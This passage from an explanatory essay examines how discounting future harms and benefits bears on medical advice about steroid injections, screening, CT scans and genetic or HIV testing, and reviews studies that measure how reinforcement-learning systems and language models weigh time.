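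With k at 0.58, the patient would also reverse her plans, but in the opposite direction to someone who puts off a vaccine. She would turn down an elbow injection more than about 15 months away, then accept it as the date came closer. A patient who says after each steroid injection that it was her last may be discounting in this way.

In the β-δ model, if the "present" means today, all the relief and all the damage come later, so β reduces both equally and doesn't change how they compare. Even if the present lasts four weeks, the steroid looks worthwhile only when β is below about 0.56.

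Suppose the patient is a pianist with a recital in three weeks. Pain in the next month would do her more harm than pain in the autumn, and if each week of that month matters at least 1.8 times as much as a later one, she should have the steroid even if the system does not discount later harms. She is giving extra weight to the recital and would give it the same weight if it were in November, though someone who saw only her choice might think she was impatient.

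### When the dispute is about the size of the harm

The calculation stops at one year, when the steroid patients were still 13 points behind. If they instead catch up gradually over the following six months, the loss rises from 6.7 to 8.4 weeks, and the break-even constant rate rises from 34 per cent to more than 80 per cent. With k at 0.58, the system now advises against the steroid as well, so changing the assumption about how long the damage lasts removes most of the disagreement about discounting.

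Physiotherapy has a similar effect. Among patients who had it, 39 per cent of those given salt water were better at four weeks, against 68 per cent of those given the steroid. With these figures for the first month and the same later figures as before, the steroid gains the patient about 2 weeks and loses her about 7. No one with anything like an ordinary discount rate would accept that, so a system should ask whether she can see a physiotherapist before it asks how much she discounts later harms.

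The later harm is much harder to measure in knees. *Effect of Intra-articular Triamcinolone vs Saline on Knee Cartilage Volume and Pain* (McAlindon, LaValley and colleagues, 2017) compared injections of the steroid triamcinolone with injections of salt water in 140 people with knee arthritis, given every 12 weeks for two years. On scans, the steroid group lost 0.21 mm of cartilage thickness and the salt water group lost 0.10 mm. Pain fell by 1.2 points on a 20-point scale with the steroid and by 1.9 with salt water, a difference that was not significant.

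If the patient loses cartilage and gets no relief, as those results suggest, there is no trade-off, and the steroid is the wrong choice under all four views. But Kolonko notes in *The Rheumatologist* that the researchers did not measure pain in the four weeks after each injection, so they could have missed relief that wore off quickly. The evidence on early relief is also poor. According to Clinical Correlations, a large Cochrane review in 2015 could not establish whether steroid injections in the knee had important benefits after one to six weeks. NICE was more confident in its 2022 British guideline. It allows the injections when other drugs fail or don't suit the patient, or to support exercise, and asks doctors to explain that relief lasts only 2 to 10 weeks.

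Nobody knows how much the extra 0.11 mm matters. When McAlindon and colleagues ran their trial, researchers had not agreed on how much cartilage a patient must lose before she notices. McAlindon told Kolonko that losing it faster makes a knee replacement more likely, which is plausible, but the trial was too short to show it. The patients also had an injection every three months whether or not the last one had helped, so the trial reveals little about the effect of a single injection.

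Later comparisons conflict. In 2022, Bucci and colleagues found that arthritis progressed at similar rates in knees injected with steroids and knees injected with hyaluronic acid, a lubricant. In 2025, Upasana Bharadwaj and colleagues reported in *Radiology* that scans showed more deterioration over two years in steroid-treated knees than in knees treated with hyaluronic acid or not injected. Neither team assigned the injections at random, and doctors may give steroids to patients whose knees are already getting worse.

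Suppose, with invented figures, that a steroid injection gives a patient 1 unit of relief this month, and that needing a knee replacement in ten years would be 20 units of harm. If later harms count as much as present ones, she should refuse the steroid when it raises her chance of a replacement by more than 5 percentage points. Discounting raises this threshold to 7.1 points at a constant 3.5 per cent a year, 8.1 points at 5 per cent, and 10 points on a hyperbolic curve with k at 0.1.

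On every one of these views, a doctor who thinks the steroid adds 2 points will recommend it, and one who thinks it adds 15 will advise against it. A long enough trial would settle their disagreement, though they might accuse each other of ignoring the future or the patient's pain. The disagreement would matter less to a patient of 85. If her chance of living ten more years is 0.3, the threshold with equal weights rises to almost 17 points, so both doctors should offer her the injection.

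## Medical tests, where harms often come before benefits

Doctors screen people who feel well to find disease before it causes symptoms. As with a vaccine, the patient accepts some harm early and may benefit years later, but the early harms can be worse than a sore arm. She may worry while she waits for the result. The test may raise a false alarm, which leads to more tests. It may also find a real cancer that would never have harmed her, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and she may then have surgery or radiotherapy she didn't need.

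*Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* (Lee, Boscardin and colleagues, 2013) collected estimates of how common these harms are. About one in 10 women who have mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer, get a false alarm. One in 100 needs a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue to examine it, and one in 1,000 is overdiagnosed. Stool tests for bowel cancer, which look for hidden blood, also give about one person in 10 a false alarm. The next step is usually a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. About 3 in 1,000 colonoscopies cause a serious complication such as a perforation or major bleeding, so stool tests lead to serious harm for roughly 3 in 10,000 people screened.

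### How long screening takes to save lives

The time to benefit is the delay between a test and when its benefit appears in a group of patients. To estimate it, Lee and colleagues combined five trials of mammography and four of stool tests. Each trial compared people randomly chosen to be invited for repeated screening with people who received their usual care. Where the published articles did not give yearly deaths, Lee and colleagues asked the trial researchers for the figures or measured them from scanned graphs. They then fitted smooth survival curves to the screened and unscreened groups and calculated when the gap between the curves reached a given size.

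| | Mammography | Stool tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prevent one death per 5,000 people | 3.0 years (1.1 to 6.3) | 4.8 years (2.0 to 9.7) |
| Time to prevent one death per 1,000 people | 10.7 years (4.4 to 21.6) | 10.3 years (6.0 to 16.4) |
| Deaths prevented per 10,000 after 5 years | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Deaths prevented per 10,000 after 15 years | 19 | 23 |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. A test's time to benefit depends on how large a benefit one is waiting for. The benefit builds up faster over time. With stool tests, it took 10.3 years to prevent the first death per 1,000 people but only another 4.3 years to prevent the second.

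Lee and colleagues thought that preventing one death per 1,000 people was a reasonable threshold, since the serious harms affect between 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. They suggest that doctors encourage screening for patients with a life expectancy above ten years, discourage it for those below three to five, and let patients in between decide by their own values. For mammography, this threshold effectively weighs one prevented death equally with one overdiagnosis. That seems strict, because most people would rather have unnecessary treatment than die of cancer, but it leaves out the hundred false alarms.

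The estimates are uncertain. After 15 years, the estimate for mammography is 19 deaths prevented, with a confidence interval from slightly worse than none to 39. Lee and colleagues counted only deaths from the cancer in question. Earlier reviews had found no difference in deaths from all causes, but cancers like these cause less than 4 per cent of American deaths, so a trial would have to be enormous to detect an effect on the total. The trials also tested several rounds of screening, so the time to benefit of a single test is probably longer. But screening may spare people symptoms sooner than it prevents deaths.

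Other tests may have different delays. Tang, Boscardin and colleagues (2015), in *Time to benefit for colorectal cancer screening*, later analysed trials of flexible sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor inspects only the lower part of the bowel. A system that advises on screening would need an estimate for each test it recommends.

### Two women of 70

Suppose two 70-year-old women ask a system whether to start regular mammograms. One is healthy, and the other has severe heart failure and a life expectancy of less than four years. In this table, the figures for deaths prevented are derived from Lee and colleagues' estimates, and the chances of survival are invented.

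| Years after first mammogram | Deaths prevented per 10,000 women | Healthy woman's chance of being alive | Ill woman's chance of being alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3 to 5 | 3.1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 5 to 10.7 | 4.9 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 10.7 to 15 | 9.0 | 0.75 | 0 |

With survival weighting, screening prevents 16 deaths among 10,000 women like the healthy woman and about 3 among 10,000 like the ill woman. If the system requires at least 10, it should recommend mammograms to the healthy woman and advise the ill woman against them. It does not discount either woman's future for time alone. It also does not count the risk of death twice, because Lee and colleagues had already removed people who died of other causes from the numbers at risk.

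Heart failure reduces the benefit of screening but not its early harms. The ill woman is as likely as the healthy one to have a false alarm after her first mammogram. She is more likely to be overdiagnosed, since finding a cancer that would take eight years to cause symptoms would help the healthy woman but not her. If screening did save her from breast cancer, she would probably gain fewer years of life.

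Discounting matters less than heart failure. If the system treats the harms as immediate and discounts the prevented deaths at 3.5 per cent a year, the healthy woman's figure falls from 16 to 12, and at 5 per cent it falls to 10.8. She should still have the mammograms at either rate, but on a hyperbolic curve with k at 0.1 the figure falls to 9.2, and the system would advise her against them. For someone whose life expectancy is seven years, a modest change in how she weighs false alarms could also change the advice, so the system should show her the figures and ask how much false alarms matter to her. Lee and colleagues warn against using their results to deny anyone screening.

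### CT scans and cancers decades later

Unlike many medical tests, computed tomography (CT) usually brings benefits before harms. A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into detailed images, which may show a doctor within minutes whether a patient needs surgery. The radiation may cause cancer in the patient decades later.

Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, estimated that the 93 million CT scans Americans had in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. If the number of scans and their doses stay the same, CT could account for about 5 per cent of new cancers each year. The risk per scan is highest in small children, at about 20 cancers per 1,000 scans for girls under one, compared with 2 per 1,000 for girls of 15 to 17. But adults have so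 many more scans that they account for about nine-tenths of the projected cancers.

Nobody has counted these cancers, so Smith-Bindman and colleagues estimated their number. They calculated the dose to 18 organs in each of about 121,000 scans from a registry of American hospitals and clinics. They applied risk models based mainly on survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, and scaled the results up to the whole country. The models are linear, so half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is completely safe. For most cancers, the extra risk phases in from 4 to 11 years after the scan. The calculation allows for patients who die of something else first, and it leaves out scans in the last year of life, about a tenth of the total.

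When Smith-Bindman and colleagues varied their assumptions, the projection ranged from 80,000 to 127,000 cancers. The extremes came from lowering and raising the organ doses by 20 per cent. This range does not cover the possibility that small doses are harmless, which would make the true figure far lower. The researchers also acknowledge that patients who need CT may die sooner than average, which would make their projection too high. It could also be too low, because they assumed that low doses do less damage per unit than high ones, and several reviews have found no such difference.

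Critics have mostly objected to the impression the projection gives. McCollough and Millman (2025), in *CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk*, argue that CT makes diagnoses more accurate and reduces deaths, and that "alarmist" reporting encourages people to avoid scans they need. They want medical staff to be able to reassure patients. This is a fair complaint about headlines that mention only the harm, but it is not evidence that the projection is wrong. Smith-Bindman and colleagues themselves call CT "frequently lifesaving", and they did not try to estimate how many lives it saves.

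A European Society of Radiology viewpoint, *Balancing patients’ benefits and risks in computed tomography*, takes the risk more seriously. It cites evidence that for every 10,000 children who have a CT scan, one or two may develop leukaemia or lymphoma from the radiation within 12 years. Children who need scans may already have a higher risk of cancer, which could exaggerate the effect, but the viewpoint still treats this evidence as support for the projections. Its explanation of why the new projection exceeds an earlier team's estimate of 29,000 cancers from scans in 2007 is less convincing. It attributes the increase mainly to growth in scanning, but the number of scans rose by only about 35 per cent while the projection more than tripled. Smith-Bindman and colleagues attribute much of the rest to better estimates of the dose, including from scans that image the same area more than once.

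*Estimation of radiation doses and lifetime attributable risk of radiation-induced cancer* notes that some researchers think the linear method overstates the risk from small doses, while others think it understates it. Rath, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Low-energy ionizing radiation and carcinogenesis*, suggest that current models may underestimate the risk.

Discounting the future counts against a mammogram but in favour of a CT scan whose harm would come years later. Suppose a CT scan spares a patient 1 unit of harm today by quickly finding the cause of her pain, but has a one in 1,000 chance of giving her a cancer in 30 years that would do 3,000 units of harm. That chance already allows for her dying of something else first, so the expected later harm is 3 units. The sizes and dates match those in the injection example, so discounting changes the advice at the same points but in the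 opposite direction. The system advises against the scan with equal weights or at 3.5 per cent a year, and recommends it at 5 per cent or with k at 0.1.

For many scans, the discount rate makes no difference. If a scan is likely to find a ruptured appendix, the patient should have the scan under any of the four views. If a doctor images the same area twice when once would do, the second exposure is a harm with no benefit. Smith-Bindman and colleagues report that 28.5 per cent of scans involve more than one pass, often without need. Even in the invented case, the size of the risk matters as much as the discount rate. If the linear model overstates the danger more than threefold, the expected harm is less than 1 unit and the patient should have the scan even if w is 1.

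### HIV results in Malawi

A test can help a patient only if she takes it and learns the result, and many people don't. In *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, Thornton (2008) tested whether small payments would lead more people to collect their results. In 2004, nurses offered free HIV tests at home to people in rural Malawi, and 91 per cent accepted. Each person drew a token from a bag to set the value of a voucher, from nothing to three dollars, which they could redeem when they collected their results. The results were ready two to four months later at tents placed at random locations, on average two kilometres away.

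Only 34 per cent of people without a voucher came to a tent to learn their HIV status. People with a voucher of any value were about twice as likely to come, and even the smallest voucher, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, made a large difference. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometres from a tent were 6 per cent less likely to come. Thornton concludes that the barriers to learning one's HIV status are easier to overcome than many people had assumed.

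Learning the result had a smaller effect. Two months later, interviewers offered to sell people condoms. Among people with HIV and a sexual partner, those who had learned their result were three times as likely to buy condoms as those who had not, but on average they bought only two more. People who learned that they did not have HIV bought no more than before.

Like the lentils in Udaipur, the vouchers may have overcome present bias, or they may only have compensated people for a round-trip walk of about four kilometres. J-PAL's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* reports that rapid testing at home raised take-up even more than payments did. That result does not show which explanation is right, because a rapid test removes both the walk and the months in which someone could decide that she would rather not know.

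About a fifth of the people Thornton offered money still did not collect their results. If the vouchers discouraged nobody, roughly a third of people would come without payment, nearly half would come only if paid, and a fifth would not come either way. Some of that last group may have been ill or travelling, but others probably did not want to know their results.

### Mammograms and present bias

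Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, tried to measure present bias from women's decisions about mammography. In an earlier working paper (2010), they analysed data on 7,021 American women aged 51 to 64 from a survey conducted every two years. About three-quarters of the women had mammograms. In the model, a mammogram has immediate downsides, mostly discomfort and worry, and improves a woman's chances of being alive and healthy two years later.

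A woman may skip a mammogram because she dislikes the test or because she cares little about the future. To tell these reasons apart, Fang and Wang needed facts that affect a woman's prospects but not how unpleasant the test is. One was whether her mother was alive or had lived past 70. If two women are alike except that one has a long-lived mother, their future health probably differs but the discomfort of the test does not. How much their choices differ then indicates how much weight they give the future.

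On these assumptions, the women's β was about 0.72, close to the 0.7 in the running example. They behaved as if they expected their β to be 0.99 in the future, so they were almost completely naive.

The method may measure fear or pressure instead of an attitude to time, because a woman whose mother died young may be more frightened of the test, or her doctor may press her harder to have it. The "present" in the model also lasts two years, so β does not measure reluctance on the day of the appointment.

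The model probably overstates the benefit as well. In Fang and Wang's data, about 8 fewer women per 1,000 died within two years among those who had mammograms than among those who did not. Lee and colleagues found that screening took three years to prevent one death per 5,000 women. The difference in Fang and Wang's data is about 40 times as large, presumably because women who have mammograms are healthier or take better care of themselves. If the model attributes too many prevented deaths to the test, women who skip it will look more short-sighted than they are. Some women may also give the future full weight and still decide against the test, since one woman in 10 has a false alarm.

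### Hope and Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is incurable and gradually destroys a person's control of movement and ability to think. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. A blood test shows with certainty whether they have the gene.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test. Only about 7 per cent took it over ten years. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, but cost does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Sixty per cent said an important reason for not testing was that they preferred to live with uncertainty, while only 20 per cent mentioned the expense and 8 per cent the time.

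Many untested people were far too optimistic about their risk of Huntington's disease. Doctors examined the participants for early signs of the disease but did not tell them what they found. Untested people whom the doctors judged at least 99 per cent certain to have Huntington's put their own risk at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them thought they had no chance of having the gene. Untested people mostly lived as if they were healthy. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not have the gene, while people who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire.

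Oster and colleagues explain this by the pleasure of hope, which is roughly the opposite of dread. In their model, an untested person can believe that she is healthy and enjoy looking forward to a healthy life, but she must then plan as if her belief were true. A test takes that belief away if the result is bad. Let a healthy life with the right plans be worth 1 and a life with the disease and the right plans be worth 0. As long as her risk is not so high that she would give up planning for a healthy life, the value of the test to her is

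p(L − h) − C

Here p is the chance that she has the gene, L is what she loses by making the wrong plans if she is ill, h is how much she values hope compared with the life itself, and C is the burden of taking the test, including any fee. Suppose p is 0.5 and L is 0.4. If h is 0.3, the test is worth 0.05 before subtracting C, so a small fee or a tiresome appointment could outweigh its benefit. If h is 0.5, the test is worth −0.05 and she should refuse it even if C is 0.

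In this model, people who avoid the test are not making a mistake, because they get years of hope in return for giving up better plans later. A designer who weights all years equally should count those hopeful years too. Oster and colleagues argue that present bias explains less of this behavior. It could make people put off an appointment, but it would not lead them to misjudge their risk or plan as if they were healthy.

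Some of the optimism may be a symptom of Huntington's, which affects thinking. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, a paper that discusses these results, raises in its title the possibility that people fail to notice their own decline. In response to a similar worry, Oster and colleagues note that even people with very mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, hardly adjusted their estimates. This reply is only partly reassuring, because mild signs are also the easiest to miss. The stated preference for uncertainty is better evidence that people don't want to know, because it doesn't depend on noticing symptoms.

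The model also suggests a different reading of the experiment in Malawi. Only about 6 per cent of people tested there had HIV. With p at 0.06 and the same L and h of 0.4 and 0.5, the test is worth −0.006, so a very small payment would be enough to change someone's mind. Small payments may therefore have worked because most people expected good news, and their success doesn't show that people had no wish to avoid the news.

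### Putting off a test or not wanting to know

As with the injection, a system can ask whether the patient would agree now to a test at a later date. A patient who is only procrastinating usually will, but one who does not want to know the result will refuse however far off the test is. The system could also offer to remove the inconvenience, for example with a home test. If a patient has already given blood for another reason and asks the doctor not to tell her one of the results, inconvenience cannot explain her request.

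Her beliefs are also evidence of why she is delaying. If she knows her risk and says she keeps meaning to book, present bias is more likely. If she insists that she is fine despite clear signs otherwise, she may be holding on to the hope that she is well. But she may also have misunderstood her risk, so the system should first find out what she has been told.

A patient can have both motives. Suppose hearing the result would cause her 1 unit of distress and acting on it would spare her 1.3 units of harm later. With a β of 0.7, a month ahead she counts these as 0.7 and 0.91, so she agrees to the test. On the day, she counts them as 1 and 0.91, so she refuses. Fear of the news stops her, but a month ahead she preferred to know, so the system has reason to help her keep to her plan. It could find a clinic that gives same-day results, which would leave her less time to back out.

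If someone consistently prefers not to know, making the appointment easier does not address her reason for refusing, and repeated reminders would only make her think about the subject again. Oster and colleagues expect that lowering the cost of a test would have little effect on such people, and that showing them what they could do differently after a result might have more. If a treatment has appeared since she last refused, the system should tell her that one exists. After that it should accept her refusal, unless someone else is at risk. A person with untreated HIV can infect a partner, which gives the system a reason to press for a test. That reason does not apply to Huntington's, though a parent's result can matter to children who may have inherited the gene.

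Oster and colleagues also warn against revealing a patient's genetic status by accident. A system with access to her full medical record might work out that she probably has Huntington's without a blood test, and give it away by suggesting that she retire early. It should ask whether she wants to know before giving advice that depends on whether she has the disease.

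## How existing AI systems weigh time

When a machine learns treatments from rewards, its designer has to choose an explicit discount factor. A language model has no such setting, so researchers estimate how it weighs time by offering it choices between outcomes at different dates and calculating which discount rate would explain its answers.

### A discount factor for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a system on hospital records to choose the doses of both. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and let the system choose among 25 combinations of doses. The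 system received a reward only at the end of the record, which was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if she died.

The discount factor, γ, was 0.99 per step. Each record covered about three days, or 18 steps, so the final reward still had a weight of 0.83 at the first step. The system did not discount over the 90 days in which deaths were counted. The reward arrived when the record ended, not when the patient died, so a death on day 4 counted the same as a death on day 89. If the system had discounted over the full 90 days, a death on the last day would have had a weight of only 0.004.

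But the same discount factor would be disastrous over longer periods. A year contains 2,190 four-hour steps, and 0.99 multiplied by itself that many times is about 3 in ten billion. This table applies several discount factors to the injection in the running example, for a patient who is certain to live the 30 years:

| γ per four-hour step | Weight after 90 days | Weight after a year | Weight after 30 years | Prevented harm |
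|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.0000000003 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.11 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.56 |

The injection breaks even at a γ of about 0.99998. With four-hour steps, even a γ of 0.999, which an engineer might think gives great weight to the future, makes the system ignore almost everything more than a few years ahead.

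The sepsis system's reward also leaves out later outcomes entirely, whereas a discount curve would reduce their weight gradually. The system receives the same +100 for a patient who leaves hospital with permanently damaged kidneys as for one who recovers completely, and a death on day 91 counts as survival. This is reasonable in an emergency, when the main concern is whether the patient will live. It would be a poor design for a system that recommends vaccines or screening, because their benefits would arrive after the record had ended. Raising γ to 1 would not help, since γ only changes the weight of harms that are included in the reward.

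### Why engineers shorten the horizon

How quickly a system discounts future rewards depends on the length of its time step as much as on γ. With γ at 0.99 and four-hour steps, a reward loses half its weight in about eleven and a half days. With hourly steps and the same γ, it does so in less than three days. To keep the same time preference, an engineer would have to raise γ to 0.9975. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) varied several settings in a sepsis system, including the length of the time step and the reward. They found that these choices could greatly change the treatments the system recommended, and advised caution in interpreting its output.

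Engineers sometimes have a good reason to choose a low γ that is unrelated to how much later harms matter. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found that a machine planning with a model estimated from limited data could end up with a better policy if it planned over a shorter horizon than the one its designers cared about, even when they judged the policy over the full horizon. This happens because the model's errors accumulate. Suppose only four patients in a certain state received a high dose, and three of them died for unrelated reasons. The system will wrongly conclude that the dose is deadly, and with a high γ it will also avoid every earlier treatment that might lead to that state. A lower γ limits how much this mistake affects earlier decisions.

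In these systems, the discount factor γ sets how much a later outcome matters and also keeps the system from drawing too much from too little data. Samiei, Precup and Masset's agent separated these two functions by learning with many discount factors while aiming at the undiscounted total. A hospital that wants later harms to count as much as earlier ones could do the same by training with whatever γ works best and then comparing the resulting policies by their undiscounted results.

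### Impatient language models

Two early studies found that language models were less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. They told each model to imagine being a survey participant paid in tokens and to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number between one month and three years after that. The larger number grew with the delay, at yearly rates from 5 to 200 per cent. The earlier payment was always a month away, which kept present bias out of the results.

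GPT-4 chose the later payment 16 per cent of the time. When Goli and Singh repeated the test in English with dollars, GPT-4's answers implied a discount rate of about 119 per cent a year. They compared this with two earlier studies in which people's rates ranged from 4 to 30 per cent. GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 per cent of the time, but was about as likely to choose it at a yearly return of 5 per cent as at 200 per cent. No fixed discount rate fits those choices, because someone with a fixed rate would wait more often for a higher return.

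The language of the question made a large difference. GPT-4 chose the later payment 29 per cent of the time in Malay and 5 per cent in Russian. On average, it was slightly more patient in languages such as German, which can use the present tense for future events. Some researchers have reported the same about people who speak those languages. Two patients with the same illness should not get different advice because they write in different languages.

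The other early study used much longer delays. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Before estimating a discount curve, they checked whether each model preferred some money to none and whether the weight it gave to later money fell steadily as the delay grew. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. Four of the other six sometimes chose $0 now over money later. The three that passed all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with a similar design.

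### Patient models and impatient people

A more recent study came to the opposite conclusion. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby, with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum after a delay of up to about six months. The answers give a value of k, per day, in the hyperbolic formula. Kirby and his colleagues had found a k of 0.013 for ordinary volunteers and 0.025 for people dependent on heroin. The language models' values were between 0.0016 and 0.0041, roughly an eighth to a third of the ordinary volunteers' value.

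The lower end of that range comes from a model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues told to answer as a heroin user. With ordinary instructions, k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It was 0.0016 for the larger Qwen3-8B and for the Claude and Gemini models they tested. These values are one-eighth to one-fifth of the volunteers'.

It is tempting to conclude that models became far more patient between 2023 and 2026. But the studies compared them with very different groups of people. To put the results on one scale, we can calculate how much money in a year would be worth as much as $100 now:

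| Who answered | Equivalent of $100 now, paid in a year |
|---|---|
| People in the studies cited by Goli and Singh | $104 to $130 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | $158 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | $191 |
| GPT-4, choices in dollars | $219 |
| Kirby's ordinary volunteers | $575 |

The models' answers differ much less than the headlines suggest, and all of them fall between the two groups of people. GPT-4 looks impatient compared with the first group but would have looked patient compared with the second. The comparison is rough, because the questionnaire's delays are shorter than a year and a hyperbola fitted to them may not hold for longer delays. Still, much of the disagreement about whether models are more patient than people comes from differences between studies of people.

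Every model in the table discounts the future too steeply to choose the injection. A k of 0.0016 a day is 0.58 a year, the same as Hardisty and Weber's figure for gains of money, at which the 3 units of illness counted as 0.16. Even someone who discounted at 4 per cent a year, the lowest rate in the table, would count them as 0.92 and refuse. So a designer should not be reassured that a model discounts the future several times less steeply than people do.

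### The shape of GPT-4o's curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied both the shape and the steepness of models' discount curves. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model would choose half the time. If $1,000 now were worth as much as $2,500 in two years, for example, the weight after two years would be 0.4.

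With hyperbolic discounting, the sum required to make up for a delay rises in a straight line as the delay grows, whereas with a constant rate it grows exponentially, like compound interest. A hyperbola fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and an exponential curve fitted them badly. Across the other models, the hyperbola fitted better as the models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues excluded any model whose answers did not form a consistent curve from their main analysis, so the result applies only to models whose answers did.

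The conclusion that large models "place considerable weight on future value" does not follow from the hyperbolic shape of the curve. A hyperbolic curve gives an outcome five years away a weight of 0.67 if the discount rate k is 0.1 a year, but only 0.05 if k is 4.

The result also does not show that GPT-4o would reverse a planned choice as the date approached. Every choice included an immediate payment, so the experiment did not test whether choices between two future payments change as their dates get closer. A model could also produce a hyperbola because it treats the later payment as uncertain, and Sozou showed that such uncertainty does not justify a reversal.

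### Answers that depend on the question

The questionnaire gives each model a fixed list of sums. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also raised the later sum until the model chose it, up to 20 times the sum available today. If a model had a stable discount rate, both methods should give about the same figure. For Qwen3-4B, the questionnaire gave a k of 0.0025, while the second method gave a median of 0.018. The model was therefore five times as patient as Kirby's volunteers on the questionnaire but less patient than them under the second method.

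Asking the models to explain themselves before answering did not reliably help. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a switching point for Qwen3-4B in 26 of the 27 questions without explanations, but in only 10 with them, because the model kept choosing the money today. It chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week, and its explanation was that the money might be useful for immediate needs. At a lower offer, its explanation had been the risk of inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days. For Qwen3-8B, explanations raised the number of switching points from 8 to 12. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it chose the later payment 34.5 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent.

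A model's explanation may also have little to do with its choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B, answering as a heroin user, chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days. When the later sum rose to $925, it chose to wait but gave almost the same explanation, still arguing for taking the money today. A doctor who read only that explanation would think the model had chosen the $47.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested how the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a smaller payment and a larger, later one after reasoning at length. The model required less extra money to accept longer waits, whereas people nearly always require more. It judged gambles almost exactly by their average winnings, so it was not generally confused about money. Qwen3-8B required more money for longer waits, as people do, although it discounted short delays only weakly. The reversed pattern in Qwen3-4B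 therefore does not show that language models in general have no time preferences.

The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than their dates do. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and sometimes stated no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum 62 per cent of the time overall, but it did so every time when that option came second and only 23 per cent of the time when it came first. Claude Opus 4.7 was much steadier, choosing the larger sum 96 per cent of the time in one order and 92 per cent in the other.

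Researchers usually correct for the order of the options by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues do. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it can hide the reason for the answer. A model that always picks the first option will choose each of two sums about half the time, and so will a model that is indifferent between them. If a system presented the injection to a patient as one of two options, a model that always picks the first could recommend it or advise against it depending only on the order of the list.

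### Money that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take into account that a benefit would arrive too late. They gave models the same choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years, but added a deadline. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum could be paid in time, so a model that took the deadline into account should have chosen that sum, however little it discounted later payments.

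The Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Most of the small open models did so less than half the time. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment in 82 per cent of cases when the deadline was two years away, and in 92 per cent when it was five. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, mostly chose whichever option came first. About half its answers were correct, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payment as before in no more than 6 per cent of cases.

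The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year payment when the deadline was under ten years away, and almost always chose it when the deadline was ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the models were applying a simple cut-off rather than working out what could be paid in time. But a ten-year cut-off gives the right answer for a payment due in ten years, so the result fits both explanations. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to move the payment to year seven and see whether the cut-off moved with it. They have better evidence from deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options. But both payments could arrive by then, so neither answer was a mistake.

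This test resembles a common medical problem. A model that recommended mammograms to the woman with severe heart failure would be making the same mistake as one that chooses a payment after the deadline. The mistake has nothing to do with discounting, so a designer could not correct it by changing w. The test does not show how often models make this mistake with patients, because medical texts discuss life expectancy and screening at length, while few texts discuss $500,000 payments with impossible deadlines.

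The answers given when there was no deadline roughly show how patient the newest models in the study are. Waiting nine and a half years to turn $20,000 into $100,000 gives a yearly return of about 18 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait 81 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 62.5 per cent. Both always waited for $300,000, a return of about 33 per cent. They therefore seem to discount much less steeply than GPT-4 did in 2023, usually at less than 18 per cent a year. But models that discount at 1 per cent and 15 per cent would both wait for the $100,000, yet give opposite advice about the injection, which breaks even at 3.7 per cent. Telling them apart would require choices with much smaller returns.

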